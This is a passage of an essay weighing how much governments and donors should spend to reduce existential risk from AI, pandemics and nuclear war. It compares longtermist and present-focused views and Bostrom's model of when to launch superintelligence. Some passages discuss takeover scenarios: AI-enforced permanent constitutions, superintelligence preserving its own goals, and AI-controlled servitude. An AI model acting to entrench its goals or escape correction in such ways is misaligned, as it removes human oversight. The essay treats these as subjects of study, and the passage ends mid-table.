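A more practical way to test the claim is to estimate the cost of specific measures, as Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley do for the US government in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and they rely mostly on the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the coming century: a 10% risk from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from nuclear war. The combined risk is about 17%, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. Since a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, on these estimates an average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

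Their measures include vaccines for the most dangerous families of virus, monitoring of waste water for new pathogens, arms control, and research on AI safety. They expect the whole set to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. A cut of 0.1 points saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation.
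2. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, that is worth $1.27 trillion.
3. If the whole benefit comes only after ten years, and the government discounts it at 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today.
4. About 80% of that, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive.

So the measures pass the cost-benefit test even though every assumption in the list is unfavorable to them. Shulman and Thornley think a cut of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic, which would make the benefits over five times the costs.

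At most $10 billion of this money, about 3% of the itemised costs, goes to AI safety and governance, and nearly all the rest goes to pandemics. Shulman and Thornley don't show that the AI spending passes a cost-benefit test by itself. But at the same rate of $646 billion per 0.1 percentage points, $10 billion pays for itself if it lowers the risk by only about 0.0015 points, or one chance in 65,000.

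On Jones's baseline assumptions, spending $400 billion, about 1.4% of one year's US GDP, would lower the risk by only about 0.005 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley expect at least twenty times as much. They cover three dangers, while Jones covers one. They also choose cheap measures that nobody has yet funded, whereas Jones assumes that risk falls smoothly as spending rises, with no unusually cost-effective measures at the start. The difference between the estimates still matters more than the moral philosophy in either paper. Shulman and Thornley support their figure of 0.1 points by arguing that the spending would need to succeed in only one in a thousand worlds like ours, which is plausible but isn't evidence.

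### Whether the longtermist argument demands too much

Shulman and Thornley also argue that governments should not use the best-known longtermist argument. The argument is that the expected number of future people is enormous, their lives will probably be good, and a future with more good lives is better. If so, extinction would be so bad that almost any reduction in its probability would justify almost any burden on people alive today.

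A government that followed this argument might pay researchers large salaries to stay away from any technology that carried a slight risk. It might build underground colonies permanently cut off from everyone else, and cut pensions, medical care and parks to pay for them. Voters would remove such a government, and Shulman and Thornley think the voters would be right to object. Cost-benefit analysis avoids this problem because it stays close to what citizens would pay for their own safety.

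They expect longtermists to lose little by settling for policy based on the interests of people alive today. The best ways of preventing extinction also save many present lives, so a government following such a policy would fund them anyway. The more measures it has funded, the less any further measure adds. In their example, the risk of a catastrophic engineered pandemic is 1% (a 10% chance of an outbreak times a 10% chance that it gets out of control). Halving either probability alone cuts the risk by half a percentage point, but halving the second after the first cuts it by only another quarter of a point.

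The exception is something like a refuge where a few survivors could rebuild civilisation. The interests of people alive today don't justify building one, because it would save hardly any of them. Shulman and Thornley would base spending on refuges on how much citizens are willing to pay for moral reasons. If Americans were willing to give an average of $5 a year for the sake of future generations, that would provide $1.65 billion a year for refuges.

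Ord replied that longtermism doesn't have to demand too much. Most people believe that a person's race or birthplace makes no difference to how much they matter, without concluding that a government may impose unlimited sacrifices on its citizens to help foreigners. One can believe the same about a person's date of birth and still limit what a government may demand. Ord also thinks that many moral views condemn extinction without counting future people. For example, someone might feel obliged not to break a chain of some 10,000 generations. His own proposals are moderate. The world spends less than a thousandth of a percent of its income on existential risk, and he would multiply that by a hundred, perhaps reaching 1% in the longer term.

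Thornley answered that they had meant only the best-known argument, and that the others, such as respect for a chain of generations, don't establish how much a government should spend. A finance ministry has to know how much an intervention must reduce the risk per billion dollars to deserve funding, and cost-benefit analysis provides that number.

Ord seems right that longtermists can consistently accept limits. But Thornley's point is more useful for policy, and both want governments to spend much more than they do now.

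### Society's budget and a donor's next dollar

If Shulman and Thornley are right about everything, including the 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk, their measures would save at least 5 million lives worldwide in expectation, because a catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion people. At $400 billion, that is $80,000 per life, or $16,000 if the true reduction is 0.5 points. This is a bargain for a government that will pay $7 million to save one citizen, but a bad deal for Hannah, because malaria nets save a life for about $4,500.

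Society can be spending far too little on preventing catastrophes even if a donor who cares only about people alive today would do more good elsewhere. The most the US government will spend to save a life is more than a thousand times what donors need to spend to save one in a poor country, so a great many preventive measures are worth funding by the government's standard but not by the donor's.

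Pure self-interest wouldn't take Hannah even that far. Suppose that $1 billion lowers the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points, which is fairly optimistic. Her $4,000 would then lower her own chance of dying by 4 in 10 billion, which is worth less than half a cent if her life is valued at $10 million. Shulman and Thornley recognise that almost everyone would benefit from a safer world, but hardly anyone would gain enough personally to justify working for one. The argument can therefore motivate individuals only if they care somewhat about other people, though they don't need to care about future generations.

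A donor can also fund campaigning for the measures instead of the measures themselves. If $10 million of campaigning raised the chance that Congress would fund the $400 billion programme by one percentage point, it would save 50,000 lives in expectation, at $200 of donors' money each, far less than it costs to save a life with nets. But the one percentage point is invented, and anyone who makes this argument has to defend such a number for a particular campaign.

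### Alexander, Nanda and Lifland

People in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, argued about the donor's version of the question in 2022. In *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, Scott Alexander (2022) wrote that AI might kill his readers and everyone they know, so it was odd to start by asking them to care about people in the year 30,000. He thought longtermists and thoughtful people with shorter horizons would rarely disagree about what to do.

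Alexander had to construct a case in which longtermists would disagree with people who care only about those alive today. Suppose you can either lift a billion people out of poverty for certain or have a 1% chance of preventing a war that would kill all 10 billion people. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, the two options are equally good for people alive today, and only a longtermist strongly prefers preventing the war. His point was that nobody ever has a way to lift a billion people out of poverty for certain.

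Neel Nanda, who worked on AI safety and had recently joined Anthropic, argued in *Post 45* (2022) that if AI has at least a 1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe in his lifetime, and engineered disease at least 0.1%, most reasonable moral views already support working on them and moral philosophy is a distraction. *Debating myself on whether extra lives lived are as good as deaths* takes a similar view because the risks are so large and neglected, but is less sure the argument would hold if they were very small.

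That August, Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, tested the claim by counting only those alive today. He estimated the cost of saving one life, or the equivalent for animals, at $375 through AI safety, $450 through animal welfare, $1,000 through preventing pandemics, $1,250 through preventing nuclear war and $4,500 through the charities GiveWell recommends. GiveWell evaluates charities by how much good they do per dollar, and the nets Hannah pays for are typical of what it recommends.

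Lifland used this list to argue against Alexander and Nanda, even though AI safety comes first in it, because he trusted the estimates only to within a factor of ten or a hundred. At that level of error the causes are about equal, so people who put existential risk far above everything else probably also need to care about future people. Otherwise they must rely on disputed claims about how much their work reduces the risk, or about how much animals matter.

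Nanda's percentages don't settle this, because they measure the size of the risk, not how much another dollar would reduce it. Spending on a 1% risk is a poor use of money if nobody can reduce it. Alexander calculated that a one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction is worth about 7,000 lives, which would cost $30 million to save through GiveWell's charities. He thought $30 million spent on existential risk could probably do much better than one in a million. Lifland doubted that this was obvious, because Alexander's threshold amounts to $3 billion for each 0.01 percentage points of risk reduced, only three times the most that one proposed fund hoped to pay.

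Alexander conceded more in his answer to Lifland than he had in his essay. He said that ordinary people don't compare cost-effectiveness when choosing between their families' survival and bigger cages for chickens, but added that his own view depended on a feeling that extinction would be extra bad, even compared with many billions of deaths. Lifland replied that it would then be more honest to say so. Saying so may or may not persuade more people, but Lifland seems to give the better account of the reasons behind such a view, because someone who thinks extinction is worse than the deaths of everyone alive already gives some weight to the future.

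William MacAskill, in his reply to Alexander, thought that any agreement between the two camps could easily end as more money flowed into the field or the evidence changed.

### What $1 billion might buy

The whole dispute comes down to one unknown. If extinction would kill 8 billion people, the cost of saving a present life depends only on how far a given sum reduces the risk:

| Cut in extinction risk from $1 billion | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
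|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | 8,000,000 | $125 |
| 0.01 points | 800,000 | $1,250 |
| 0.0028 points | about 222,000 | $4,500 |
| 0.001 points | 80,000 | $12,500 |
| 0.0001 points | 8,000 | $125,000 |

If the spending lowers extinction risk by 0.01 percentage points, it saves lives at less than a third of the cost of GiveWell's charities, but if it lowers the risk by only 0.001 points, it costs nearly three times as much per life. The break-even reduction is 0.0028 points, or one chance in 36,000. GiveWell's estimate of $4,500 per life dates from 2022, and the cost varies by charity, but a more recent figure would make little difference. Even at $9,000 per life, the break-even would only fall to 0.0014 points.

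Nobody could measure whether spending a billion dollars had cut the probability of extinction by one in 36,000. People have to rely on judgement, and their estimates differ by a factor of several hundred. In the comments on Nanda's essay, one person thought $10 billion would be more than enough to cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points, which is at least 0.01 points per billion. Another expected the next $10 billion to achieve ten times that, but the $90 billion after it to do far less. Shulman and Thornley's minimum is only 0.00025 points per billion, though they count a wider class of catastrophes and most of the spending they consider is on pandemics. The break-even point lies in the middle of this range.

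A single judgment can change Lifland's estimates by a factor of ten or more. His figure of $375 per life for AI came from an old estimate by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that an extra $100 million a year would cut the risk from AI by 1%. He assumed thirty years of spending and a 10% risk, and took the 1% to mean a hundredth of that risk, or 0.1 percentage points. If 80,000 Hours meant a full percentage point, the cost falls to $37.50. For pandemics, he started with a paper whose figures imply about $104,000 per life, judged it too conservative, and used a hundredth of that cost.

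The effect could also be negative. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1,000) pointed out that many people trying to reduce AI risk accuse others in the field of making it worse. He feared that $100 billion a year from a government might do net harm. This worry is stronger for AI than for malaria nets, because safety research can make AI systems more useful and so speed up the development it is meant to make safe.

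The table also favors AI safety in other ways. It assumes that an existential catastrophe kills everyone, though the term also covers a permanent tyranny that most people would survive. It also counts lives rather than years of life, and nets mostly save young children, who have more years ahead of them than the average person. Hannah might reasonably want AI safety to beat nets by a factor of two or three before moving her donation on these grounds.

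The comparison also depends on when the explosion happens, so her credences matter again here. On the narrowest person-affecting view, only people who are alive now count, and as *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* explains, the later a catastrophe comes, the less they lose. Jones's typical American is 40 and has 40 years left. He would lose about 36 of those years if everyone died in 2030, but only 16 if it happened in 2050. On a wider view that counts everyone who will exist anyway, including children born before the catastrophe, delay reduces the loss by less.

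Advanced AI could also benefit people alive today by curing diseases that would otherwise kill them, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom has used their interests to argue for accepting some risk. Someone who cares only about people alive today has good reason to want their government to spend more on AI safety. Whether they should also donate to AI safety before malaria nets depends on how much the donation would reduce the risk. That reduction could plausibly be ten times what is needed to do as much good as the nets, or a tenth of it.

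## What concern for future generations adds

The case for Hannah's donation depended on how much a billion dollars would lower the risk of extinction, which is unknown. The size of that reduction matters much less if future people count too, because nearly everyone who could ever live does not exist yet. Longtermists argue that an intelligence explosion is one of the few events through which people alive now could affect them. Their case is far stronger than the case based on present interests, but only if the danger is temporary and what follows it lasts.

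### Bostrom's argument and the step an explosion supplies

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimates how many potential lives are lost by delaying space settlement. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10 trillion stars. If 10 billion people could live around each, more than 10 trillion potential lives would be lost for every second of delay. Bostrom nonetheless concludes that a utilitarian, who wants the greatest total well-being, should put safety far ahead of speed, because galaxies last for billions of years, while nobody can hasten or postpone settlement by more than some decades. If settlement would last a billion years, raising the probability that it happens by one percentage point is worth 10 million years of delay.

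The argument doesn't depend on humanity settling space. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, point out that recorded history covers 5,000 years, while humanity would have over 200,000 years left if it lasted as long as a typical mammalian species, and the Earth may stay habitable for another billion. According to Thornley's *Summary*, they defend one claim about which actions have the most value and another about what people ought to do. Someone could accept the claim about value and still think that morality lets them put their own child first.

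Over centuries, the effects of most actions fade or become impossible to predict. Someone who endowed a hospital in 1500 could not have predicted any effect on the world of 2026. Extinction is the usual exception because it is permanent, and an intelligence explosion may add others. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by MacAskill published by Forethought, describes how a dominant government could make a constitution permanent. The government would train an AI to understand and enforce the constitution, give it control of the police and the army, and store copies of it in several places. It would periodically restart the original to check whether later versions had drifted. Until now, rulers have died and their successors have had different aims, but this arrangement would remove both sources of change.

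MacAskill's personal estimate, which isn't based on a model, is that events this century will resolve about a third of the uncertainty over how good the long-term future will be, and that most of this will come from events other than extinction or an AI takeover. The same essay also weakens Bostrom's argument. If humans died out, MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation, and about 50% likely that aliens would settle our region of space if no species from Earth did. Another civilisation would therefore replace ours in about three cases out of four. If these replacements would be as good as we are, preventing extinction is worth only about a quarter as much as it would be if nobody could replace us.

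### MacAskill's doubts about the hinge of history

The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote that we live during the hinge of history. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) gave this claim a precise meaning and concluded that it was probably false. He measured how influential a time is by the expected good that a given sum can do when spent directly at that time. He wanted to know whether altruists should spend their money or invest it. At a 5% real return, money grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years, so a longtermist should spend now only if today's opportunities are extraordinary.

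MacAskill's main objection concerns base rates. Suppose a trillion trillion people are still to come and you might be any of them, before considering any evidence. Your chance of being among the million most influential is then one in a million trillion, about the chance of being dealt three royal flushes in a row. Even with only a hundred trillion people to come, the chance is one in 100 million, and raising it to 10% takes evidence that multiplies the odds by about 10 million. A good medical trial that just reaches statistical significance multiplies them by about three. The arguments about superintelligence were informal, so MacAskill thought that anyone who seemed to be at the hinge had more probably made a mistake.

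He added that people's influence has grown with their knowledge. An educated European in 1600, who believed that witches could raise storms, would have done more good by leaving money to us than by spending it. Our successors will presumably know more than we do, so the same reasoning favors leaving money to them.

Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, replied that MacAskill's definition assumes humanity will survive and settle the stars, whereas people who believe we live at the hinge of history usually do so because survival is in doubt. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the present generation is the last. If it is, the million most influential people come from fewer than 8 billion. That possibility alone makes the starting probability about one in 77,000, which is more than ten trillion times MacAskill's figure. The mistake is to divide by the average future population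 instead of averaging the chance over the possible population sizes. Mogensen also found the line between spending and investing unclear. For instance, MacAskill counts time spent recruiting other altruists as investment but seems to count lasting changes in values as spending.

Another reason to distrust the tiny starting figure is that the same reasoning would make it just as improbable that we are among the first hundred billion or so humans, yet if the future is vast, we are. MacAskill accepted that our early position is strong evidence for a higher figure, and so is fast growth, which cannot last. Growth of 2% a year for 10,000 years would require 10^19 economies the size of today's for every atom in the galaxy. He thought this made it plausible that the most influential people would live in the next few thousand years, though not that they are alive now.

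He has since moved much closer to the view he criticised. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that reasoning from mechanisms had predicted Covid and AI progress better than assuming that broad trends continue. He also argued that the next five or ten years are special because AI can grow from a tiny part of the economy to a large one only once. He admitted that his comparison of track records was informal and that superforecasters do not share many of his views. Hannah has little need for the base rates because she already has a credence in an explosion by 2030, but she does not have a credence that an explosion would settle anything permanently.

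### Why high risk makes survival worth less

Bostrom's figure of 10 million years tacitly assumes that humanity will get its billion years if it survives the danger at hand. David Thorstad, who also has doubts about the explosion itself, shows in *High risk, low reward* how much depends on this assumption.

Suppose each century that humanity survives is worth *v*, and each carries the same risk *r* of extinction. The expected value of the future is:

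v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% per century, that comes to only four centuries' worth. At 0.1%, it comes to nearly a thousand.

Now suppose somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves later centuries as they were. The chance of surviving the century rises by f·r. Survival brings this century's value plus the expected value of everything afterwards, which is v + v(1 − r)/r, or simply v/r. So the gain is:

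f·r × v/r = f·v

The value of cutting the risk by a given fraction does not depend on how high the risk is. A higher risk leaves more to remove, but it shortens the future being saved in the same proportion. Cutting the risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century whether the risk was 20% or 2%, and eliminating it for the whole century is worth just one century.

Pessimism about risk lowers the value of reducing it even more when the reduction is measured in percentage points. A one-point reduction is worth 0.01 × v/r, which is five years of human existence if the risk stays at 20%, compared with Bostrom's figure of 10 million years.

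Thorstad tries several changes of assumption that might help the pessimist, but none makes reducing risk astronomically valuable. At 20% risk per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth half a century if the value of each century grows in proportion to its number, and 4.5 centuries if it grows with the square of the number. Cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century at once is worth five-ninths of a century.

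The repair that works is a *time of perils*, a period of unusually high existential risk after which the risk falls to a low level and stays there. If the risk is *r* this century and *q* in every later one, survival is worth v/q instead of v/r, and the gain becomes f·r·v/q. With f = 10%, r = 20% and q = 0.1%, that is 20 centuries instead of 0.1. The drop has to be both soon and deep, as the gains from the same 10% cut show, in centuries of value:

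| Dangerous centuries, including this one | Later risk 1% | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 20 | 200 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 8.3 | 82 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 2.8 | 27 |
| 50 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Thorstad compares a person who faces a 20% chance of death on each day of one weekend with a person who faces it every day for a year. The first should spend a great deal on staying alive. The second will almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time left.

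He doubts the usual reasons for expecting the risk to drop. Settling other planets protects people from asteroids, but Toby Ord estimates the total risk this century at one in six and the risk from all natural causes at only one in 10,000. Political unity would make governments care more about global dangers, but China and India each hold over 15% of the world's people, so their concern would grow less than sevenfold. Leopold Aschenbrenner has modelled how richer societies buy more safety, but in his model the danger comes from consumption, whereas the danger from AI and engineered disease comes from technology.

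People who worry about AI usually give another reason to expect the risk to fall: a safe superintelligence could stop wars, engineered plagues and rival AIs. Thorstad mentions this only in a footnote, where he sets it aside as too large a question for one paper. He has not refuted it, but his general complaint still applies. Pessimists think risk is high because new technology is destructive, and future technology will be more powerful, so they need to explain what would keep the risk down. The formula's figure of 0.1% per century also has to hold for something like a thousand centuries. An AI-enforced constitution might manage that, but it could also make a tyranny permanent, so ending the time of perils this way is good only if the constitution is the right one.

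Even if Hannah gives the drop only a 10% chance and otherwise expects the risk to stay at 20%, the same cut is worth about 2.1 centuries, roughly twenty times what it would be worth with no chance of the drop. She should probably lower that estimate. Thorstad (2024) argues in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that correcting three common errors puts the value of reducing risk substantially below the leading estimates.

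### Gloor, Vinding and future suffering

All of these formulas treat a future century as a good thing. If *v* is negative because the future contains more suffering than happiness, a long and safe future is a catastrophe. Lukas Gloor's *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* makes a case for working on AI that applies even then. Gloor argues that AI smarter than people would probably also be better at preserving itself and its goals, so its initial goals could shape the world for a very long time. Some possible outcomes involve suffering on an enormous scale, for example if an AI used vast numbers of sentient programs as tools. People who hope for a wonderful future and people who mainly want to prevent suffering therefore both have reason to work on AI.

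*Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* is Magnus Vinding's point-by-point reply to Gloor's essay. Vinding also gives priority to preventing suffering, so the two disagree mostly about facts. He thinks the argument conflates two meanings of "intelligence": skill at cognitive tasks, where a program may beat every human, and the ability to achieve large goals, which belongs to a whole economy with its tools, mines and division of labour. On his view, a single system can't outgrow the economy just by getting better at cognitive tasks. Better AI also depends on progress in many industries, so he expects growth to be gradual and widely shared. He sees little reason to expect one fixed set of goals to govern the future when many owners and systems are competing, and he would put more effort into improving values and institutions generally.

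Evidence from 2026 counts partly against both Vinding and MacAskill. METR found a marked acceleration at one company that uses its own models for research, which is more concentrated than Vinding's account suggests. But that company still depends on others for chips, electricity and customers. Vinding's strongest argument is against a single runaway machine, and lock-in doesn't require one. MacAskill's essay for Forethought also describes AI-enforced treaties between countries, neither of which dominates the other. If those are feasible, the initial goals of AI systems matter a great deal even in a world of many powers, and Vinding's institutional work seems to be part of the same effort as shaping those goals.

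### Fanaticism

Because the gain is proportional to 1/q, the safest future anyone can imagine tends to dominate the expected value. Suppose Hannah thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of a guardian so reliable that later risk is one in a billion per century. With such a guardian, the 10% cut is worth 20 million centuries, which contributes 20,000 centuries to its expected value. Everything else she believes contributes about two, so the result depends almost entirely on a guess in which she has little confidence.

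Philosophers call a way of choosing *fanatical* if it prefers any chance, however tiny, of a large enough good to a smaller good that is certain. If Hannah chose this way, she would give her savings to a stranger who promised a trillion trillion happy lives in return, even if she thought the promise was almost certainly false.

Longtermists often reply that the probabilities in AI are not tiny. This is true for the world as a whole, since many researchers put the risk of catastrophe above 1%. It is less clearly true of Hannah's $4,000 gift, which might change the risk by 4 in 10 billion on a fairly optimistic estimate. Still, nobody calls people fanatics for voting, even though a single vote rarely decides anything, and it seems reasonable to judge her gift as part of a larger effort. However, the reply doesn't address the one-in-a-thousand guardian, because that probability is about how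 long the future lasts.

A bolder reply is to accept fanaticism, because rejecting it also leads to problems. Someone who could save one life for certain might swap that for a 90% chance of saving ten. They could then keep swapping, each time cutting the chance by a tenth and multiplying the lives by ten. Every swap looks good, but after 131 of them the chance of saving anyone is about one in a million. Anyone who rejects the final gamble has to say which swap was a mistake.

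One could instead ignore all probabilities below a threshold. But if the threshold is one in a million, 10,000 donors who each have a one-in-10-million chance of preventing a disaster will all do nothing, even though together they had a one-in-a-thousand chance. One could also cap how much good additional lives can add, but this implies that beyond some point another trillion happy people hardly matter. None of these answers is comfortable, but for practical purposes it may be enough to leave out the extreme cases and see whether the decision changes.

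### Decisions that change and decisions that don't

Hannah's donation passes that test. The least hopeful estimate in the comparison with malaria nets was that $1 billion lowers extinction risk by 0.0001 percentage points. Suppose that a century holds 10 billion lives and that a life that begins counts as much as a life saved, which person-affecting views deny. If the risk stays at 20% per century for ever, the $1 billion adds 50,000 lives at $20,000 each, so nets are still better at $4,500 per life. If the risk drops to 0.1% per century after this one, it adds 10 million lives at $100 each. So even without assuming a billion-year future, AI safety is the better donation if she gives the drop at least about a 2% chance, or about 8% if she accepts MacAskill's discount for replacement civilisations.

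Counting future generations multiplies the harm a project does as well as the good. If a project accidentally speeds up dangerous AI, the long future makes that harm larger by the same factor, so longtermists have more reason than others to check whether a project helps at all.

If present interests already persuade someone that governments should spend more, concern for future generations changes only which dangers come first. Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of people with a war that kills everyone. For people alive today the two are almost equally bad, but for a longtermist most of the loss comes from losing the last 1%. That makes refuges a good investment, whereas Shulman and Thornley could justify them only by appealing to citizens' moral concern.

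Concern for future generations also favours work on problems that might not kill anyone. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends preventing autocracy after human-level AI arrives, delaying decisions about who governs space, and making new global arrangements explicitly temporary. Someone who cares only about people alive today has good reason to fear an autocrat but little reason to care who owns other solar systems. Forethought also recommends slowing the intelligence explosion. Bostrom reckons that a few years' delay would barely reduce the value of the long-term future, but some people alive today would die during that delay.

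## Whether to want the explosion sooner or later

About 170,000 people die every day. If an intelligence explosion would bring cures for most of what kills them, then for each year it is delayed, up to 62 million people would die who could have been saved. But if researchers use that year to make the explosion safer, the delay might save everybody. Two people can therefore agree that the explosion is an urgent matter and still disagree about whether to delay it. Hannah could give her $4,000 to a campaign for a slowdown or to a campaign against one.

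Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* put safety far ahead of speed because it counted future generations. His *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) leaves them out and reaches a very different conclusion.

### Bostrom's comparison with surgery

Opponents of AI development often compare it to Russian roulette, in which a healthy player risks death for no good reason. Bostrom instead compares it to bypass surgery for a patient with severe heart disease. The operation could kill the patient today, but without it the disease will certainly do so before long, and a successful operation would add many healthy years.

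His simplest model offers two options, launching superintelligence now or never. The average person alive has about 40 years left (a world life expectancy of 73, minus a median age of a little over 30, rounded). After a successful launch, he assumes, medicine would hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That is about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when:

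(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

The threshold is high mainly because of the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. The threshold is also high because the only alternative is never to launch. A patient who would accept terrible odds when the only alternative is no surgery might refuse them if the surgeon would be much better next year.

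### How long to wait

Bostrom therefore lets the risk fall by a fixed fraction each year as safety research advances. Waiting has a cost, since the average person has a 2.5% chance of dying in any given year. But someone who dies while waiting loses the long life only if the launch would have succeeded. So another year is worth waiting for, roughly, when it lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than 2.5% times the chance of success. In his formula, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to:

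(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is today's yearly death rate (2.5%), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (0.07%), and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. For a few starting points, the formula gives these waits:

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if risk starts at 20% | at 50% | at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 14 years |
| 5% | 32% | none | 9 years | 18 years |
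| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest waits come at moderate rates of progress, because waiting reduces the risk little when safety research is very slow, and the work is soon done when it is very fast. The risk remaining at launch, shown in the second column, is more alarming than the waits. If the risk falls by 5% a year, people who care only about their own life expectancy should launch while there is still a 32% chance that everyone dies.

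Bostrom adds several complications, which mostly move the date by a few years. For a risk that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the basic wait is 9.4 years. If people discount future years of life at 3% a year, distant centuries matter less and the wait rises to 11.3 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the wait falls to 6.7 years. People become more cautious if each extra year is worth less the longer a life already is. At the rate Bostrom takes from health economics, doubling a lifespan makes it only about 1.7 times as valuable, and the wait rises again to about 8.5 years.

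Age makes a bigger difference. With the same risk and no discounting, someone with ten years left to live should want to wait only four months and accept a 48% risk. Hannah's son, who has perhaps 75 years left, should want to wait nearly 15 years, until the risk is below 11%.

Prioritarians think that benefits to the worse off count for more. The old and the sick can't wait long, and the poor have less to lose, so Bostrom concludes that this view favours an earlier launch. The opposite follows if a life is more or less complete at seventy, because then the young have the most to lose. He rejects the idea that a life is complete by then, partly because old people, who are in a position to judge, seem to reject it. In one study of hospital patients over 80, more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

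### Fast development and a late pause

Safety research is unlikely to advance at a steady rate, and Bostrom's practical advice depends on this. Researchers can study only weaker systems until a superintelligent one exists, but then they can test it under controlled conditions and use its help before its developer deploys it widely. Bostrom expects very fast progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then a long slowdown as the tractable problems run out.

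A short pause is most valuable at that point. Suppose a 10% risk remains when the system is ready, and a year of work on it would remove nine-tenths of that. The year lowers the risk by 9 percentage points, while the delay does as much harm as a little over 2 points of risk. A second year at the same rate would lower the risk by only 0.9 points, so it isn't worth waiting for. In many of his scenarios the best pause lasts between a few months and a few years, and in several it is best to hurry beforehand to reach this productive stage sooner.

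He also prefers a policy to a fixed date, launching early if safety tests go well and waiting if they don't. But passing a single test in his model provides little evidence about a system's risk, since a system with a 10% risk of catastrophe passes 90% of the time and one with a 20% risk passes 80% of the time.

The advice assumes a clear gap between having the system and deploying it, though Bostrom acknowledges that there may be no single moment of launch. That is a serious problem in an intelligence explosion, because the developer would use each system internally to build the next one, and much of the danger could arise during the pause. The developer also needs a large enough lead to pause, and Bostrom puts current leads at a few months. Hurrying to build the system could shorten them further.

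A badly designed pause could do harm. Research might move to less careful countries or into secret military projects. Chips and better algorithms could accumulate during the pause and make progress explosive once it ends. A temporary ban might also become permanent. Bostrom thinks the least hazardous pause is one in which the leading developer uses its lead to take precautions, because such a pause ends on its own when a rival catches up. Governments could impose longer pauses, but with a greater risk that they last too long.

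### Objections and Bostrom's answers

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds the paper reckless because it sometimes favours an immediate launch even at a 95% risk of extinction. In the basic model this happens only if safety work lowers the risk by less than about 0.06% a year, when waiting would achieve almost nothing. His other objections are harder to answer. One is that people want more than a long and pleasant life for themselves, and many, including Häggström, care about later generations. He also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent, and wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

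Häggström expects Bostrom to defend himself by saying that these are only calculations from one moral view. Bostrom gave roughly this defense when online commenters raised similar complaints. He said he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct and doesn't endorse it as the whole of ethics. It may be part of a more complex view, or one bloc in a "moral parliament", an imagined assembly in which each moral theory a person takes seriously has some seats. Some commenters were not satisfied, because the paper's most quotable lines, such as the comparison with surgery, appear without that qualification. Bostrom replied that the subtitle limits the paper to "existing people". It does, but his critics are right that this limit largely determines the answer.

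One commenter pointed out that in Bostrom's simplest model, accepting a 97% chance that everyone dies, in return for a 3% chance that everyone gets 1,400 years of life, is exactly as bad as killing 97% of people for certain to give the rest those years. Almost everyone would find the killing monstrous, yet the gamble seems worse because it would probably leave nobody to carry on. Bostrom answered that the model shows only when life expectancy rises, and doesn't make such a risk acceptable. He added that killing people may differ morally from letting a technology proceed, and that killing 97% of people to benefit the rest produces extremely unequal outcomes.

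Another commenter asked what happens if people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. In the example with a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, this modest concern for the future lengthens the wait from 9 years to almost 20 and cuts the risk at launch from 19% to 6%. I think this is the most useful of the objections, because it doesn't require anyone to accept longtermism.

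One further complaint is that the model's worst outcome is death, although an AI controlled by a few people could keep everyone else in a servitude worse than death. Another is that the model treats longer life without superintelligence as a side case. Bostrom agrees that longer life would change the answer. If people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, fewer people would die during a 50-year wait than during a ten-year wait now. But he notes that longevity medicine has advanced slowly so far.

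### Jones on growth and the risk of extinction

Bostrom's result depends on people living longer, and a paper Charles Jones wrote before his model of safety spending helps explain why. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Jones asked what one-time risk of extinction would be worth taking for an AI that raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year.

The answer depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so total welfare has a ceiling that even infinite wealth can't exceed. These are the highest acceptable risks:

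| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
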